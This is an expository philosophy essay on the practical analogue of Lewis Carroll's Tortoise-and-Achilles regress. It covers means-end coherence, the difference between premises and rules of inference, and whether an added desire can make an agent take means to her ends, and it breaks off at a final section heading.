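# The practical version of Lewis Carroll's regress: can means-end reasoning be a desire?

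## Means-end coherence and Carroll's dialogue of the Tortoise and Achilles

The practical version of Lewis Carroll's regress is an argument about how a person gets from having an aim to acting on it. It is modelled on Carroll's short comic dialogue about logic, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), in which a Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument, and then every further premise that Achilles offers, but never draws the conclusion. About a century later, James Dreier, Peter Railton and other philosophers made a parallel argument about action. They considered a woman who has aims and knows what would achieve them, but never does any of it. They argued that one more desire, the desire to do what achieves her aims, would not get her to act.

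Much of the interest in the question comes from a view that philosophers associate with David Hume, that practical rationality consists only in taking suitable means to one's ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), this view appears to threaten the authority of morality, because acting morally may sometimes serve none of a person's ends, and she would then not be irrational to refuse. The regress raises the question of whether such a view can account even for taking the means to one's ends.

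### Ends, means and coherence

An end is what someone aims to do or bring about. Nora, for example, flies abroad on the 20th and her passport has expired, so her end is to renew it in time. She may merely desire this, meaning that the prospect attracts her to some degree. A desire can coexist with a contrary one, and she would also like to stay at home. Or she may intend to renew the passport, meaning that she has settled on doing so and the matter is closed unless something reopens it.

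A means is anything that helps to bring about an end, whether by causing it or in some other way. Playing one measure is a means to playing the sonata that contains it, and registering for a conference is a means to attending it. Nora's means is to hand in a form at the passport office before it closes today. Her means-end belief is that handing in the form will get the passport renewed in time or, in a stronger version, that she will not get it renewed in time otherwise.

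Suppose that Nora intends to renew the passport and believes that she will do so only if she now intends to hand in the form, but she does not intend to hand it in. She has not forgotten the deadline or changed her mind about the trip. Philosophers call it means-end incoherence, or instrumental incoherence, when someone intends an end, believes that intending some means is necessary for it, and does not intend the means. Means-end coherence is the absence of this combination.

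The wording is this careful because several people who resemble Nora are not incoherent. Someone who intends to go to Alaska, and believes that flying would get him there, need not intend to fly, since he may be planning to go by sea. So the belief has to concern a necessary means. A dentist who intends to remove a tooth may believe that she cannot do it without causing pain, yet not intend the pain. She is not incoherent, because she expects the tooth to come out whether or not she intends it to hurt. (The case would be different if she did not intend to use her instruments.) So the belief has to be that *intending* the means is necessary. And a first-year student who intends to earn a doctorate need not intend now to submit the final paperwork, because she can trust herself to form that intention in a few years. With all these conditions, clear cases of incoherence may be quite rare, as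 the philosopher Joseph Raz has pointed out.

John Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, states most of this in a single formula. Rationality requires of a person that, if at the same time she intends E, believes that E will come about only if M does, and believes that M will come about only if she intends it, then she intends M. In his example, the Queen intends to catch a plane at ten the next morning and believes that she will catch it only if she is awake at six. If she also believes that she will be awake at six only if she intends to be, and does not intend to be, she is irrational. But if she is getting up at five to feed the corgis, she will be awake at six anyway, and she can lack that intention without fault.

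The irrational Queen is right about the plane, the hour and her own sleeping habits, and all her other beliefs may be true too, so more information would not help her. Derek Parfit (2001) describes an opposite case, in which a man falsely believes that his hotel is on fire and jumps into the canal. He has no reason to jump, since there is no fire, but jumping may be quite rational given what he believes. True beliefs are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for coherence.

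Some philosophers think this account is too narrow because it covers only intentions and necessary means, and that it should also cover desires. They have a point, since people do take means to things they merely want. But a desire requires less of a person than an intention does. If Nora wants a cigarette, knows she would have to go out for one, and stays in, she need not be incoherent, because she may simply want other things more. Her inaction over the form looks like a breakdown because there she has an intention. How certain the person is also matters. The encyclopedia describes someone who believes he will arrive on time only by stealing his neighbour's car, which he refuses to do, but who gives himself a very small chance of making it by bicycle. Philosophers disagree about whether he may still intend to arrive on time, or may only hope and aim to.

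On the narrow-scope reading, given Nora's end and her belief, rationality requires her to intend to hand in the form. On the wide-scope reading, it requires her only to avoid having the end and the belief without the intention. She can do that by intending to hand in the form, dropping the end, or revising the belief. To see the case for the wide-scope reading, suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If rationality requires him to intend the killing, and people ought to do what rationality requires, then he ought to intend the killing, which is hard to believe. On the wide-scope reading, he could comply by giving up his intention to stay in power. The wide-scope reading has its own difficulties, and the dispute is still open.

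Broome's formula is wide in scope, and he warns against detaching its consequent. "Necessarily, if X then Y" and X do not together entail "necessarily Y". Similarly, someone who has a reason to (intend the means if she intends the end), and who intends the end, need not have a reason to intend the means. Broome is agnostic about whether people always have a reason to be coherent. In an interview with 3:AM, he compared an intention to a contract. The law requires someone who has made a contract to fulfil it, and rationality requires someone who intends an end to intend what she believes to be the necessary means. This describes the requirement, but not what goes on in a person who meets it, or what is missing in a person who, like Nora, has the end and the belief but does not intend the means.

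### The race-course with no end

Carroll's Tortoise has stopped at a similar point in a piece of reasoning about triangles. Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford under his real name, Charles Dodgson, published the dialogue in the philosophical journal *Mind*. Achilles has just overtaken the Tortoise, in defiance of Zeno's ancient argument that he never could, and is sitting on its back. The Tortoise offers him another race-course, one that most people think they can finish in two or three steps. It takes a fragment of the first proposition in Euclid's geometry:

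- **A.** Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B.** Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z.** Those two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles agrees that Z follows logically from A and B, so that anyone who accepts A and B as true must accept Z as true. The Tortoise then gets him to agree that a reader might accept A and B but not the hypothetical "If A and B are true, Z must be true". Achilles says that such a reader had better take to football, but grants that the reader is not yet under any logical necessity to accept Z. The Tortoise asks to be treated as that reader and challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z.

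Achilles has arguably lost already. He began by saying that A and B are enough for Z. By granting that a reader who accepts both is under no necessity until he also accepts the hypothetical, he has made the hypothetical into something that the argument lacked. So he does the natural thing and asks the Tortoise to accept it:

- **C.** If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise is happy to accept C as soon as Achilles has written it in his notebook. Now, says Achilles, you must accept Z. Why? Because if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise observes that this is another hypothetical, and that someone who failed to see its truth might accept A, B and C and still not accept Z. Achilles therefore asks for that one as well:

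- **D.** If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts D too, then asks what would happen if it still refused to accept Z. Achilles answers that logic would tell it that it had no choice. The Tortoise replies that whatever logic is good enough to tell it is worth writing down, so E goes into the notebook. When the narrator passes the spot some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far and says there are several million more to come.

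No single step in the dialogue is where the Tortoise cheats, though it is easy to feel that it does. Both before and after Achilles adds C, the Tortoise accepts statements from which Z follows but has not drawn Z. C is true and the Tortoise sincerely accepts it, but C is about A and B, and the Tortoise now has A, B and C to reason from. D is about those three, and once D is in the notebook there are four. Each hypothetical describes only the step from the statements accepted before it, and adding it gives the Tortoise one more statement to reason from. The statements also get longer each time, which is why the Tortoise describes its course as a series of distances that grow, whereas Zeno's shrink.

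### Premises and rules

Achilles never gets a rule of inference, and a small formal system shows what difference one makes. Such a system has formulas. It may have axioms, which are formulas we may write down at any point, and rules, which let us write down a new formula based on formulas already written. The best-known rule, modus ponens, lets us write Q when we already have P and P → Q ("if P then Q"). A derivation from some premises is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom, a premise, or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines.

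Take away all the rules. The last of those options disappears, so every line of every derivation is now an axiom or a premise. The formulas that one can derive are therefore the axioms and the premises, and nothing else. Start with A and B as premises and no axioms, and one can derive A and B. Add C and one can derive A, B and C. Add D, add the Tortoise's other thousand hypotheticals, add infinitely many: each contributes itself. All of them contain Z as a part, but Z never gets a line of its own. (Achilles could of course add Z as a premise, but then he would not have derived it from A and B.)

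Now put modus ponens back, and write C in the equivalent form A → (B → Z). The derivation takes five lines:

1. A (premise)
2. B (premise)
3. A → (B → Z) (premise C)
4. B → Z (from 1 and 3 by modus ponens)
5. Z (from 2 and 4 by modus ponens)

D plays no part, and even C is there only because the letters A, B and Z hide the content of the sentences. A is a general statement about all things and B describes a case of it, so Z follows directly from A and B under the usual rules for "all" and "if". Achilles therefore did not need C if he had suitable rules, and C could not help him if he had no rule at all.

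Axioms and rules of inference are not equally necessary, since a system can do without axioms. Natural deduction, which Gerhard Gentzen devised in the 1930s, is one such system. One of its rules lets us assume P, derive Q, and then write P → Q and discard the assumption. We can use this rule to prove P → (Q → P), which many older systems have as an axiom. We assume P, then Q. Since we already have P, we can write Q → P and discard the assumption Q. We can then write P → (Q → P) and discard the assumption P. The proof uses no axioms, and its conclusion depends on no remaining assumptions.

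Rules can also be traded for axioms, but only up to a point. One can replace the rule "from P-and-Q, write P" with the axiom (P and Q) → P, because modus ponens will then deliver P from P-and-Q. The matching axiom for modus ponens itself is P → ((P → Q) → Q). But getting from this axiom, P, and P → Q to Q takes two applications of modus ponens, the very rule being replaced. Some other rule might serve instead, but a system needs at least one rule to yield anything beyond its starting formulas. Achilles is in effect trying repeatedly to replace modus ponens with an axiom when he has no other rule left.

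In *Rules and Self-Citation*, Simchen (2023) suggests that Achilles should have offered the Tortoise a premise that mentions itself. This premise, C′, is that if A, B and C′ are true, Z must be true. If the Tortoise accepts A, B and C′, it cannot then refuse to accept that Z follows from them, because C′ states that it does, so the Tortoise has no further premise D to ask for. But conditionals that cite themselves can be used to prove anything, by the reasoning known as Curry's paradox. Simchen avoids this problem with a pair of conditionals, each of which cites the other.

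This does seem to remove the Tortoise's excuse for asking for one more line, but it does not produce Z. In a system without rules, C′ is one more formula and, like the others, adds only itself. Simchen grants that what remains is "a failure or refusal to draw the relevant conclusion", but thinks that the Tortoise's position then loses most of its interest, since to accept a licence to infer just is to treat the inference as licensed. That may be right if the worry was whether the inference is legitimate. But a licence only permits an inference, and a Tortoise with a complete notebook and no further demands has still not concluded that the sides are equal. The main difficulty is this failure to infer, and the endless list results from trying to fix it by giving the Tortoise more things to accept.

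For the same reason, copying modus ponens into the notebook would not help Achilles. The Tortoise would accept it, but only as another premise, line 1,002. Something is a rule because someone reasons in accordance with it, so the same sentence can be a premise for one person and express another person's rule. Gilbert Ryle, whom Simchen quotes, put it this way: "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." A formal system obscures this a little, because it specifies which formulas one may derive and presupposes someone to derive them. Philosophers disagree about what that person needs in order to do this, whether a habit, a skill or some kind of insight.

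### What Carroll meant by it

Carroll draws no moral from the dialogue, which ends with a pair of puns on the characters' names. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a collection of essays on the piece, Moktefi and Abeles (2016) report that no logician published a reply to it in Carroll's lifetime, that more than 120 years of discussion have produced no accepted resolution, and that many scholars doubt he had a specific purpose in writing it. Moktefi and Abeles think he was more serious than that, and place the dialogue within his long study of hypotheticals.

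Carroll's only known comment on the paradox is in letters to G. F. Stout, the editor of *Mind*. He told Stout that the paradox depends on the fact that, in a hypothetical, the truth of the if-clause, the truth of the then-clause and the validity of the sequence are "three distinct propositions". Engel (2005), in *Dummett, Achilles and the tortoise*, takes this to be Carroll's own version of the distinction between a premise and a rule. That may be generous, since Carroll calls the validity of the sequence a proposition, and Achilles keeps writing down propositions as premises. The distinction can be found in the story, but Carroll might not have put it in those terms.

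Engel sorts the later readings into four families. The most common concerns premises and rules. Other readers deny that the Tortoise's state of mind is possible. They argue that someone who accepts P and "if P then Q" but will not accept Q either has not understood the word "if" or is not sincere. W. V. Quine used the regress to argue against the idea that logic rests on conventions. We need logic to apply a general convention about what implies what to particular sentences, so logic cannot come from such conventions.

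Engel is most interested in reading the dialogue as being about what he calls the force of logical reasons. He distinguishes three questions: whether A and B imply Z, whether someone with good grounds for A and B would be reasonable to believe Z, and what actually moves a mind to believe Z. A full justification of modus ponens would answer the first two but not the third, because a person can acknowledge the justification and still not make the inference. Engel supposes that the Tortoise also accepts that correct reasoning requires it to accept Z, and then that this requirement has an absolute rational justification. These claims are stronger than any Achilles proposes, but they too become further premises, which the Tortoise can accept without inferring Z.

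## Why adding a desire does not make an agent take the means to her ends

In the practical version of Carroll's dialogue, desires replace the lines in Achilles's notebook, and an action replaces the conclusion. James Dreier gave the argument in a 1997 chapter, "Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality", and published a revised version in 2001. He calls it the Tortoise argument, as Jollimore (2005) notes in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*. It concerns a woman named Ann, who has a desire and knows how to satisfy it, but whose desire does not move her to act. Dreier's conclusion about the status of instrumental reasons and Railton's related use of the regress both depend on whether the argument about Ann works.

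### Ann and the means-end rule

Suppose Ann is sitting in a cold room. She wants to be warm, and she correctly believes that she will get warm if she closes the window, which is within reach. She has no fondness for fresh air, and closing the window would not frustrate any of her other desires. Yet she has no inclination to close it, not even a slight one that laziness overcomes.

Hume would have had trouble saying what is wrong with Ann, whose belief is rational. In the introduction to the book in which Dreier's argument appeared, Cullity and Gaut (1997) explain that Hume could criticise a desire only for resting on an irrational belief. They think it is obviously irrational to want an end, rationally believe that some action is the best means to it, and not want to do that action. Their point does not depend on whether anyone like this has ever existed.

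Ann breaks a rule that Dreier calls M/E, for means and ends. As Jollimore reports it, the rule tells anyone who wants to do one thing, and thinks that doing a second thing will achieve it, that she ought to do the second. For Ann, the first thing is getting warm and the second is closing the window.

Taken literally, M/E requires too much. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, describes a hiker who has run out of water in the desert. The Devil offers him a pint of cold ale in exchange for his child's soul. He desires the ale and knows how to get it, so by M/E he ought to hand over the soul. Hubin prefers to reply that the hiker does have a reason to do so, but that his other reasons far outweigh it. In another of Hubin's examples, someone longs for the respect of an estranged brother, and a psychosurgeon offers to produce it by operating on the brother's brain. Here there may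 be no reason at all to accept, since the person wanted respect that he had earned. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, objects to the rule's reliance on desire because he thinks nothing requires people to take the means to things they merely happen to want.

The rule also applies to means that are not necessary. According to M/E, the traveller who could reach Alaska by air or by sea ought to fly and also ought to sail, but it seems that at most he ought to do one or the other. Dreier himself makes the logical point in a 2006 conference paper, with an example from chess. A player in check must move the king, put a piece in the way, or capture the attacking piece, but it does not follow that she must move the king.

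None of this excuses Ann. She has no competing desires, the window is the only means at hand, and she would be content to get warm this way. If wanting to be warm seems too weak to require anything of her, we can suppose that she intends to be warm. She breaks the rule on any sensible wording of it, which is all the argument requires.

### What a further desire would have to do

Ann does not want to close the window, but saying so only restates the problem. If she did close it to get warm, she would want to close it, but that desire is what her wish for warmth and her belief about the window ought to have produced. Cullity and Gaut credit Thomas Nagel with the relevant distinction. Whenever someone is motivated to act, she has a desire to act, because having the desire is part of being motivated. It does not follow that the desire explains how she came to be motivated.

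Perhaps the missing desire is a more general one. People who take the means to their ends might have, besides their other desires, a standing desire to take such means, which Ann was born without. Natural selection would presumably favour creatures that had it. Suppose Ann now acquires this desire, D1, to comply with the means-end rule. She also believes, correctly, that she will comply with the rule by closing the window.

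She still does not close the window. D1 is a desire to comply with the rule, and she believes that closing the window would satisfy it, just as she already wanted to get warm and believed that closing the window would warm her. To act on either desire, she needs the means-end disposition, which is the tendency to take what she believes are the means to her ends. She lacked this disposition from the start, and if she had had it, she would have closed the window without D1.

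Someone might reply that closing the window is not a means to complying with the rule, because it is complying with the rule. Hubin counts such cases as means and ends too, though he admits that this is somewhat artificial. In his example, climbing Everest is how one climbs the tallest mountain in the world, though it does not cause one to climb it. Whatever we call the relation, a woman who wants to climb the tallest mountain and knows that it is Everest still has to set off for Everest, and Ann still has to get up because she wants to comply.

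Adding a desire to act on D1, which we can call D2, does not help her either. She believes that she would be acting on D1 if she closed the window in order to comply with the rule. So she has one more end and one more belief about how to achieve it, but she still does not move from them to the action. The same problem arises if we add a desire to act on D2, then a desire to act on that desire, and so on, and this series is the practical regress.

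Making the desires stronger would not stop the regress. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, holds that desires are, roughly, pleasant or unpleasant thoughts, and that a desire is strong if the person would feel strong pleasure when fully picturing what she wants. On this view, we can easily imagine Ann taking great pleasure in the thought of a warm room, and even more in the thought of being a person who takes the means to her ends, but still staying in her chair.

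Replacing the whole series with a single desire would not help either. If D1 is fully general, it is already a desire to take the means to every end Ann has, including the end of complying with the rule, so it covers what D2 and its successors were supposed to add. D1 then resembles the premise about itself that Simchen offered the Tortoise, and it has the same limitation, since the list of desires no longer has to grow but Ann still does not close the window.

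Here are the two series side by side.

| | The Tortoise accepts | It still has to | Ann has | She still has to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | A and B | infer Z from A and B | the desire to be warm, and the belief that closing the window will make her warm | close the window because of these |
| After one addition | C as well | infer Z from A, B and C | D1 as well, and the belief that closing the window would satisfy it | close the window because of D1 and this belief |
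| After two additions | D as well | infer Z from A, B, C and D | D2 as well, and the belief that closing the window to comply would satisfy it | close the window because of D2 and this belief |

*Constructivism and particularism* describes the Tortoise as "stuck with only premises and no way to do anything with them". Ann likewise has only desires and beliefs, with no way to use them. Jollimore makes a similar point about her in a note on his own version of the instrumental principle, which is about goals rather than desires, as Dreier's is. He says Ann need not acknowledge the principle, but she must be motivated to act as it requires.

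The regresses in the table also differ slightly. Achilles adds one sentence at a time, whereas Ann gains both a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it at each step. If she acquired D1 without realising that closing the window would satisfy it, ignorance could explain her inaction, so the argument has to include the belief every time.

Cullity and Gaut reject another possible defence of the extra desire, that without D1 Ann may not have been irrational at all, because a rule does not bind someone who does not care about complying with it. In their view, someone who has an end must either be motivated to pursue an acceptable means or abandon the end, whatever she desires about the means or the norm itself. They compare someone who does neither to someone who believes the premises of a modus ponens argument but neither draws the conclusion nor gives up a premise. That person is irrational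 however little she was inclined to believe the conclusion.

They seem to be right, because the alternative leads to its own regress. Suppose that Ann's failure to get warm was irrational only if she wanted to comply with the rule. Then her failure to act on that desire, D1, should be irrational only if she also wants to act on D1, and so on with D2. We would never reach a desire whose neglect was irrational without a further desire. If we may criticise Ann for neglecting D1 without asking whether she has a further desire, we could have criticised her in the same way for neglecting her desire to be warm.

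### A proof, and its assumptions

So far the argument has gone through the added desires one at a time and invited the reader to see that the rest will be similar. A proof by induction makes this explicit. It shows that something is true at the first stage of a series, and that if it is true at any stage it is true at the next. The proof requires three assumptions about Ann:

1. Her failure is complete. The means-end disposition never operates in her on any desire or combination of desires, whether old or new.
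2. An added desire can make a difference only if she acts on it as an end, by way of a belief about how to achieve it.
3. She has no other route to closing the window.

Before we add another desire, Ann wants to be warm. Because her failure to take the means to her ends is complete, this desire does not lead her to close the window. Nothing else would lead her to close it, so she does not.

Suppose that she does not close the window when she has *n* added desires, and that she then gains one more. The new desire does not lead her to close it by way of a means-end belief, again because her failure is complete. Nor does it make her act on any of her earlier desires, since it could do so only if she acted on it. She still has no other route to closing the window. So she does not close it with *n* + 1 added desires and, by induction, does not close it with any finite number of them.

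Induction on *n* does not by itself cover an infinite stock, but a direct argument does. Suppose that Ann had infinitely many desires and closed the window. Either one or more of those desires led her to do so through a means-end belief, which contradicts the first assumption, or something else did, which contradicts the third. (The direct argument works for finite stocks too. The induction follows the order in which a patient helper would add the desires, but strictly we could do without it.)

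This result is no deeper than the observation that a formal system without rules of inference yields only its axioms and premises. Anyone who grants the assumptions should expect it, so the question is whether to grant them.

### Complete failure

Hubin thinks a person can plainly desire an end and not be motivated to take the necessary means. He is more cautious about someone whose own values do not move her at all. He calls her an anomalous case, meaning that she is odd conceptually as well as psychologically, because he thinks the concept of valuing something for its own sake includes typically being motivated by it. If she is not motivated to bring about what she supposedly values, that is direct evidence that she does not value it, though other evidence might outweigh it.

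If Ann never takes the means to her ends, she cannot reach for a glass in order to drink, or say that she is cold in order to get someone to close the window. Nearly everything that might reveal her desires to us is something people do as a means. She could still shiver or smile involuntarily. On Fehige's account, these reactions could be signs of desires, but on some other accounts an agent like this has no desires at all.

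The main point of the regress survives even if nobody could be like Ann. Suppose someone proposes to add a desire, any desire, to any agent so that she will take the means to her ends. If the means-end disposition does not operate on that desire in her, she will not act on it. If it does, she will take the means, but then she already had the disposition, and the new desire has only given it something to operate on. In either case, acting on the desire cannot first give her the disposition. This dilemma applies to ordinary people as much as to Ann, and I think it states the argument better than the story about her does.

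The phrase "or combination of desires" in the proof also matters. Imagine an agent who is never moved by a single desire but is always moved by two that recommend the same action. If she had one desire, adding another that recommends the same action would get her to act. However, her failure is not complete, since the disposition does operate in her when she has at least two such desires.

### Effects of a desire besides acting on it

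The proof assumes that an added desire works only by being an end on which Ann acts. This is false of many real desires, which also direct people's attention and keep them awake at night. Giving Ann D1 might startle her into closing the window, or even permanently repair her means-end disposition, as a drug conceivably might. The proof does not rule out such effects; it only assumes that they do not occur.

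But if D1 worked like a drug, it would not matter what D1 was a desire for. A desire to hear a brass band might have had the same effect. In setting out an argument by Bernard Williams, Cullity and Gaut distinguish two ways a person's awareness of a reason may lead to a new motivation. The awareness may guide her to the motivation, or the motivation may be just "an eccentric causal consequence" of it. Whoever suggested that Ann was one desire short meant that she would close the window because she wanted to comply and saw that closing it was the way to do so. If D1 merely startled her into closing it, the suggestion would be wrong, even though she would end up warm.

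Adding a desire could also help if "the desire to take means" were just a name for the means-end disposition. The agent would then take the means to her ends without first having to act on that desire as an end. The proof does not settle whether such a disposition counts as a desire.

### Other routes to the window

The least realistic assumption is that Ann has no other way of coming to close the window. She might close it out of habit. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, discusses Warren Quinn's example of a bizarre state that disposes a person to turn on any radio she sees to be off, though she need not want to hear anything. Ann could have a similar tendency to close open windows. Or she could come to want to close this window for its own sake, and if she can just close it, she needs no means-end belief.

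In each of these cases Ann gets warm, but she does not close the window in order to get warm. It is therefore safer to conclude only that, however many desires we add, Ann never does one thing *as a means* to another. Habits and brute tendencies are not counterexamples to this narrower conclusion, which does not need the assumption about other routes.

We could try to make up the difference by supposing that, whenever Ann has an end and believes that some action would achieve it, she acquires a new desire to do that action for its own sake. When she is hungry and believes that there is soup on the stove, she finds herself wanting to go to the stove. From the outside she might look like anyone else. But something has to produce these desires in response to what she wants and what she believes would achieve it, and this is very nearly a description of the means-end disposition. The new desires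 would be its results, and whatever produces them would not itself be another desire on which she acts.

### When the disposition works some of the time

Nora, who did not hand in her passport form, differs from Ann. She presumably bought a ticket for the 20th in order to travel, so the means-end disposition has operated in her at least once. Her failure is partial because the disposition operates on some occasions or desires but not on others.

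A further desire can help someone like Nora. Suppose she often neglects the means to her ends and wants to stop. One evening she sets a reminder on her phone and arranges to meet a friend outside the passport office. She takes these means to stopping because her disposition to take the means to her ends happens to be working that evening. Her desire to stop is much like Ann's D1, the desire to comply with the rule. It helps Nora but not Ann because Nora sometimes acts on her desires.

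Hubin's character Amelia is in a comparable position. She regularly says things to her overbearing mother that provoke conflict, although she does not want conflict. When she sets about controlling the habit, she is already taking a means to an end. She hopes that harmony will eventually give them a healthier relationship, but only standing up to her mother would do that, so she might succeed in controlling herself and get no closer to what she most wants. In a further variation, she cannot have a healthy relationship without sacrificing all her other ends, but she keeps spending time and effort on it as long as she wants one. Hubin then advises her to get rid of the desire, if she can do so without giving up too much. Removing a desire can therefore help, as adding one can, but Amelia could follow this advice only by taking some means to losing the desire.

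Taking one means does not guarantee taking the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the story of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book. He could easily accept the commission, which he must do first, but even then he is very unlikely to write the review. Nora's reminder could fail too if she switched it off and went back to sleep. A further desire only improves her chances of taking the means to her ends, and how much depends on what causes her failures.

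A constructed example with invented numbers makes this more exact. Suppose that each of Nora's relevant desires independently moves her to hand in the form with probability *p*. One desire fails to move her with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* desires all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one of them moves her is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Let *p* be 0.6 for Nora. If she has only her desire to travel, she hands in the form with probability 0.6. If she also has a desire to stop neglecting things, both desires fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so she hands in the form with probability 0.84. A third desire would raise this to 0.936. For Ann, *p* is 0, so each of her desires is certain to fail, and the formula gives 0 however many desires she has.

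Even a tiny *p* is very different from zero when there are many desires. If *p* is 0.01, two desires give a probability of about 0.02, and one might mistake such a person for Ann. But 299 desires give just over 0.95, and with enough of them the probability comes as close to 1 as we like. If *p* is exactly 0, the probability stays at 0 however many desires we add.

The formula overstates Nora's chances by treating her desires as independent, because a single cause, such as tiredness, often defeats all of a person's desires together. Suppose that on one day in five she is so exhausted that no desire moves her, and that on other days each desire moves her with probability 0.75. One desire still works 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 of the time, as before. But two desires now work only 0.75 of the time instead of 0.84, and no number of desires can take her above 0.8. On her exhausted days she is in Ann's position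 with respect to the form. She can do better than 0.8 only by arranging on a good day for the form to be handed in without her, for instance by giving it to a friend.

Ann has no good days on which to make such arrangements. If she wants to become someone who takes the means to her ends, she can't do so by acting on that desire, because acting on it would require her to take means. The regress rules out this way of acquiring instrumental rationality from nothing, but not others. A small child presumably comes to take means to ends by growing up and practising, without first forming a desire to acquire the ability and acting on it. A surgeon who knew how to repair Ann's brain could do so without Ann taking any steps herself. A person who is disposed to take the means to what she wants for only a few of her desires may be able to use those few to extend the disposition to more.

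## Whether the tendency to take means could itself be a desire

Ann cannot start taking the means to her ends by acting on a further desire to take them. But perhaps the tendency to take means is itself a desire, one that moves people without being an end they act on. If so, Nora has this desire and Ann lacks it, and philosophers who hope to explain all action by desires and beliefs can do so without adding anything else. Whether this works depends on what counts as a desire.

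### Two uses of the word

Ann wants to be warm. Being warm is what her desire is for, and philosophers call this the desire's content. She can think about being warm, form beliefs about how to get warm, and find out later whether she got what she wanted. Some philosophers also use "desire" more broadly, for any tendency that affects what a person does, and a tendency need not have a content.

David Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, discusses the view that a person's reasons for acting must appeal to inclinations he already has, including desires and dispositions to desire. He quotes Stephen Darwall's example of someone who smells an apple pie and perhaps tries to get a piece. Before he smelled it, this person may have had no desire for pie, or for anything to eat, but only a disposition to want pie once he knew there was some to be had. That disposition was not one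 of his goals, and arranging to smell more pies would not have gotten him something he wanted.

In *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, May (2013) does not count a mere disposition to pass from one mental state to another as a desire, because such a disposition does not specify a goal that the transition serves. He refers to Dreier's 1997 chapter for a defence of this view. James Lenman, whom May criticises, uses "desire" more broadly. He thinks that anyone who reasons must accept some norms of reasoning, and that to accept them is to have desires. May replies that a norm can govern someone's reasoning without being part of the content of any of her desires. For example, many people presumably reason by modus ponens without believing that it is a good form of inference.

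In Lenman's broad sense of "desire", the disposition to take the means to one's ends could well be a desire. The practical regress would not count against this, because it concerns only desires that Ann has to find a way of satisfying. But we already knew that she lacked this disposition, so calling it a desire tells us nothing new about her.

A similar dispute arises over choices between identical things. Michael Smith, in *Beyond Belief and Desire* (2011), describes a shopper who faces three identical boxes of cereal, wants them equally, and takes the middle one. Smith thinks she exercises a capacity to pick when her desires leave her indifferent. Someone might object that she must have had a desire for things in the middle. Smith replies that if this desire shows itself only when there is a tie to break, and if having some such desire is part of being rational, then the two descriptions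 differ only in wording.

We can apply the same test to the supposed desire to take means. If its only effect is to make a person take the means when she has some other desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, then it is just the means-end disposition. Nora's desire to stop neglecting things has other effects. It led her to set a reminder, and she would be pleased to hear that she had become more reliable. A toddler who drags a chair to the cupboard to reach the biscuits has the means-end disposition but presumably no wish to be reliable. Once Ann has D1, she has a desire to take means but lacks the disposition to take them.

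### If desires are dispositions to act

Smith also defends a dispositional account of desire, on which to desire an end is, roughly, to be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about. This explains why two people with the same desire may act differently if their beliefs differ. It also covers desires without any particular feeling, such as the desire to keep one's keys in the usual pocket.

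The account seems to imply that no one could be like Ann. If she wanted to be warm, she would be disposed to do what she believes will make her warm. She believes that closing the window will make her warm, so she would be disposed to close it. But we supposed that she has no such disposition, so she does not want to be warm. The same reasoning applies to any other end she might have, so she has no desires at all.

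This does not support the view that Ann was one desire short. A desire to be warm, in this sense, would make her tend to close the window, but we supposed at the start that she had that desire, and it is not a desire to take the means to her ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the suggestion that some tendency towards instrumental rationality is part of what a desire is. If so, every desire comes with some tendency to take means, and nobody needs a separate desire to supply it. D1 would bring such a tendency, but so would any other desire, such as a desire to hear a brass band.

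However, the argument that Ann has no desires overlooks that something can block a disposition. A glass packed in foam is fragile even though it will not break if we drop it. Suppose a lesion in Ann's brain blocks every transition from an end to a means, and that if a surgeon removed it, she would immediately get up and close the window. It would then be natural to say that she was disposed to close it all along and so, on the dispositional account, that she wanted to be warm all along. She would still have failed completely to take the means to her ends, because the disposition never operated. If the surgeon instead had to build the connection from scratch, Ann had no disposition to unblock and so, on this account, no desires.

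So the dispositional account rules out only some versions of Ann. It also allows for Nora, who can want her passport renewed and be disposed to hand in the form even if one afternoon she doesn't act on that disposition.

### Feeling, attention and learning

Even if the surgeon had to build the connection from scratch, it may be hard to believe that Ann wants nothing. Suppose she shivers, keeps thinking about the fire in the next room, and notices every movement of the curtain. She is delighted when a neighbour comes in and shuts the window, and after a few visits the sound of his footsteps cheers her up, although she never calls him. These reactions all concern warmth and stop once the room is warm, but she has none of them in order to get warm. On Fehige's account, they could be signs of a desire.

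A defender of the dispositional account could call these states wishes or feelings and keep the word "desire" for something that tends to produce action. This distinction would mark a real difference. A woman watching a football match at home may want her team to win but do nothing because she believes she can't affect the result. If she came to believe that telephoning the referee would help, she might at least be tempted to do it. Ann does believe she can do something about the window, but she isn't tempted to do it.

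Still, the defender has to set aside much of what people ordinarily use to judge what someone wants. A better account would probably treat a tendency to act as one typical mark of desire among several. Ann could then have desires, though stunted ones, and be wholly unable to act on them. This makes the original story about her possible again, but it does not make the means-end disposition another desire. A full list of what she feels, notices and learns about warmth could leave out anything that would move her to go to the window.

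Learning might seem to be an exception. Suppose that Ann once knocked the window shut with her elbow and enjoyed the warmth that followed. In many animals, such a reward makes the preceding movement more likely. If the same is true of Ann, she may develop a habit of nudging windows shut when she is cold. But the habit might persist after she learned that the window was broken and no longer kept out the cold. If she closed it *as a means* to getting warm, she would lose her reason to close it as soon as she learned this.

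### What joins a desire to a belief

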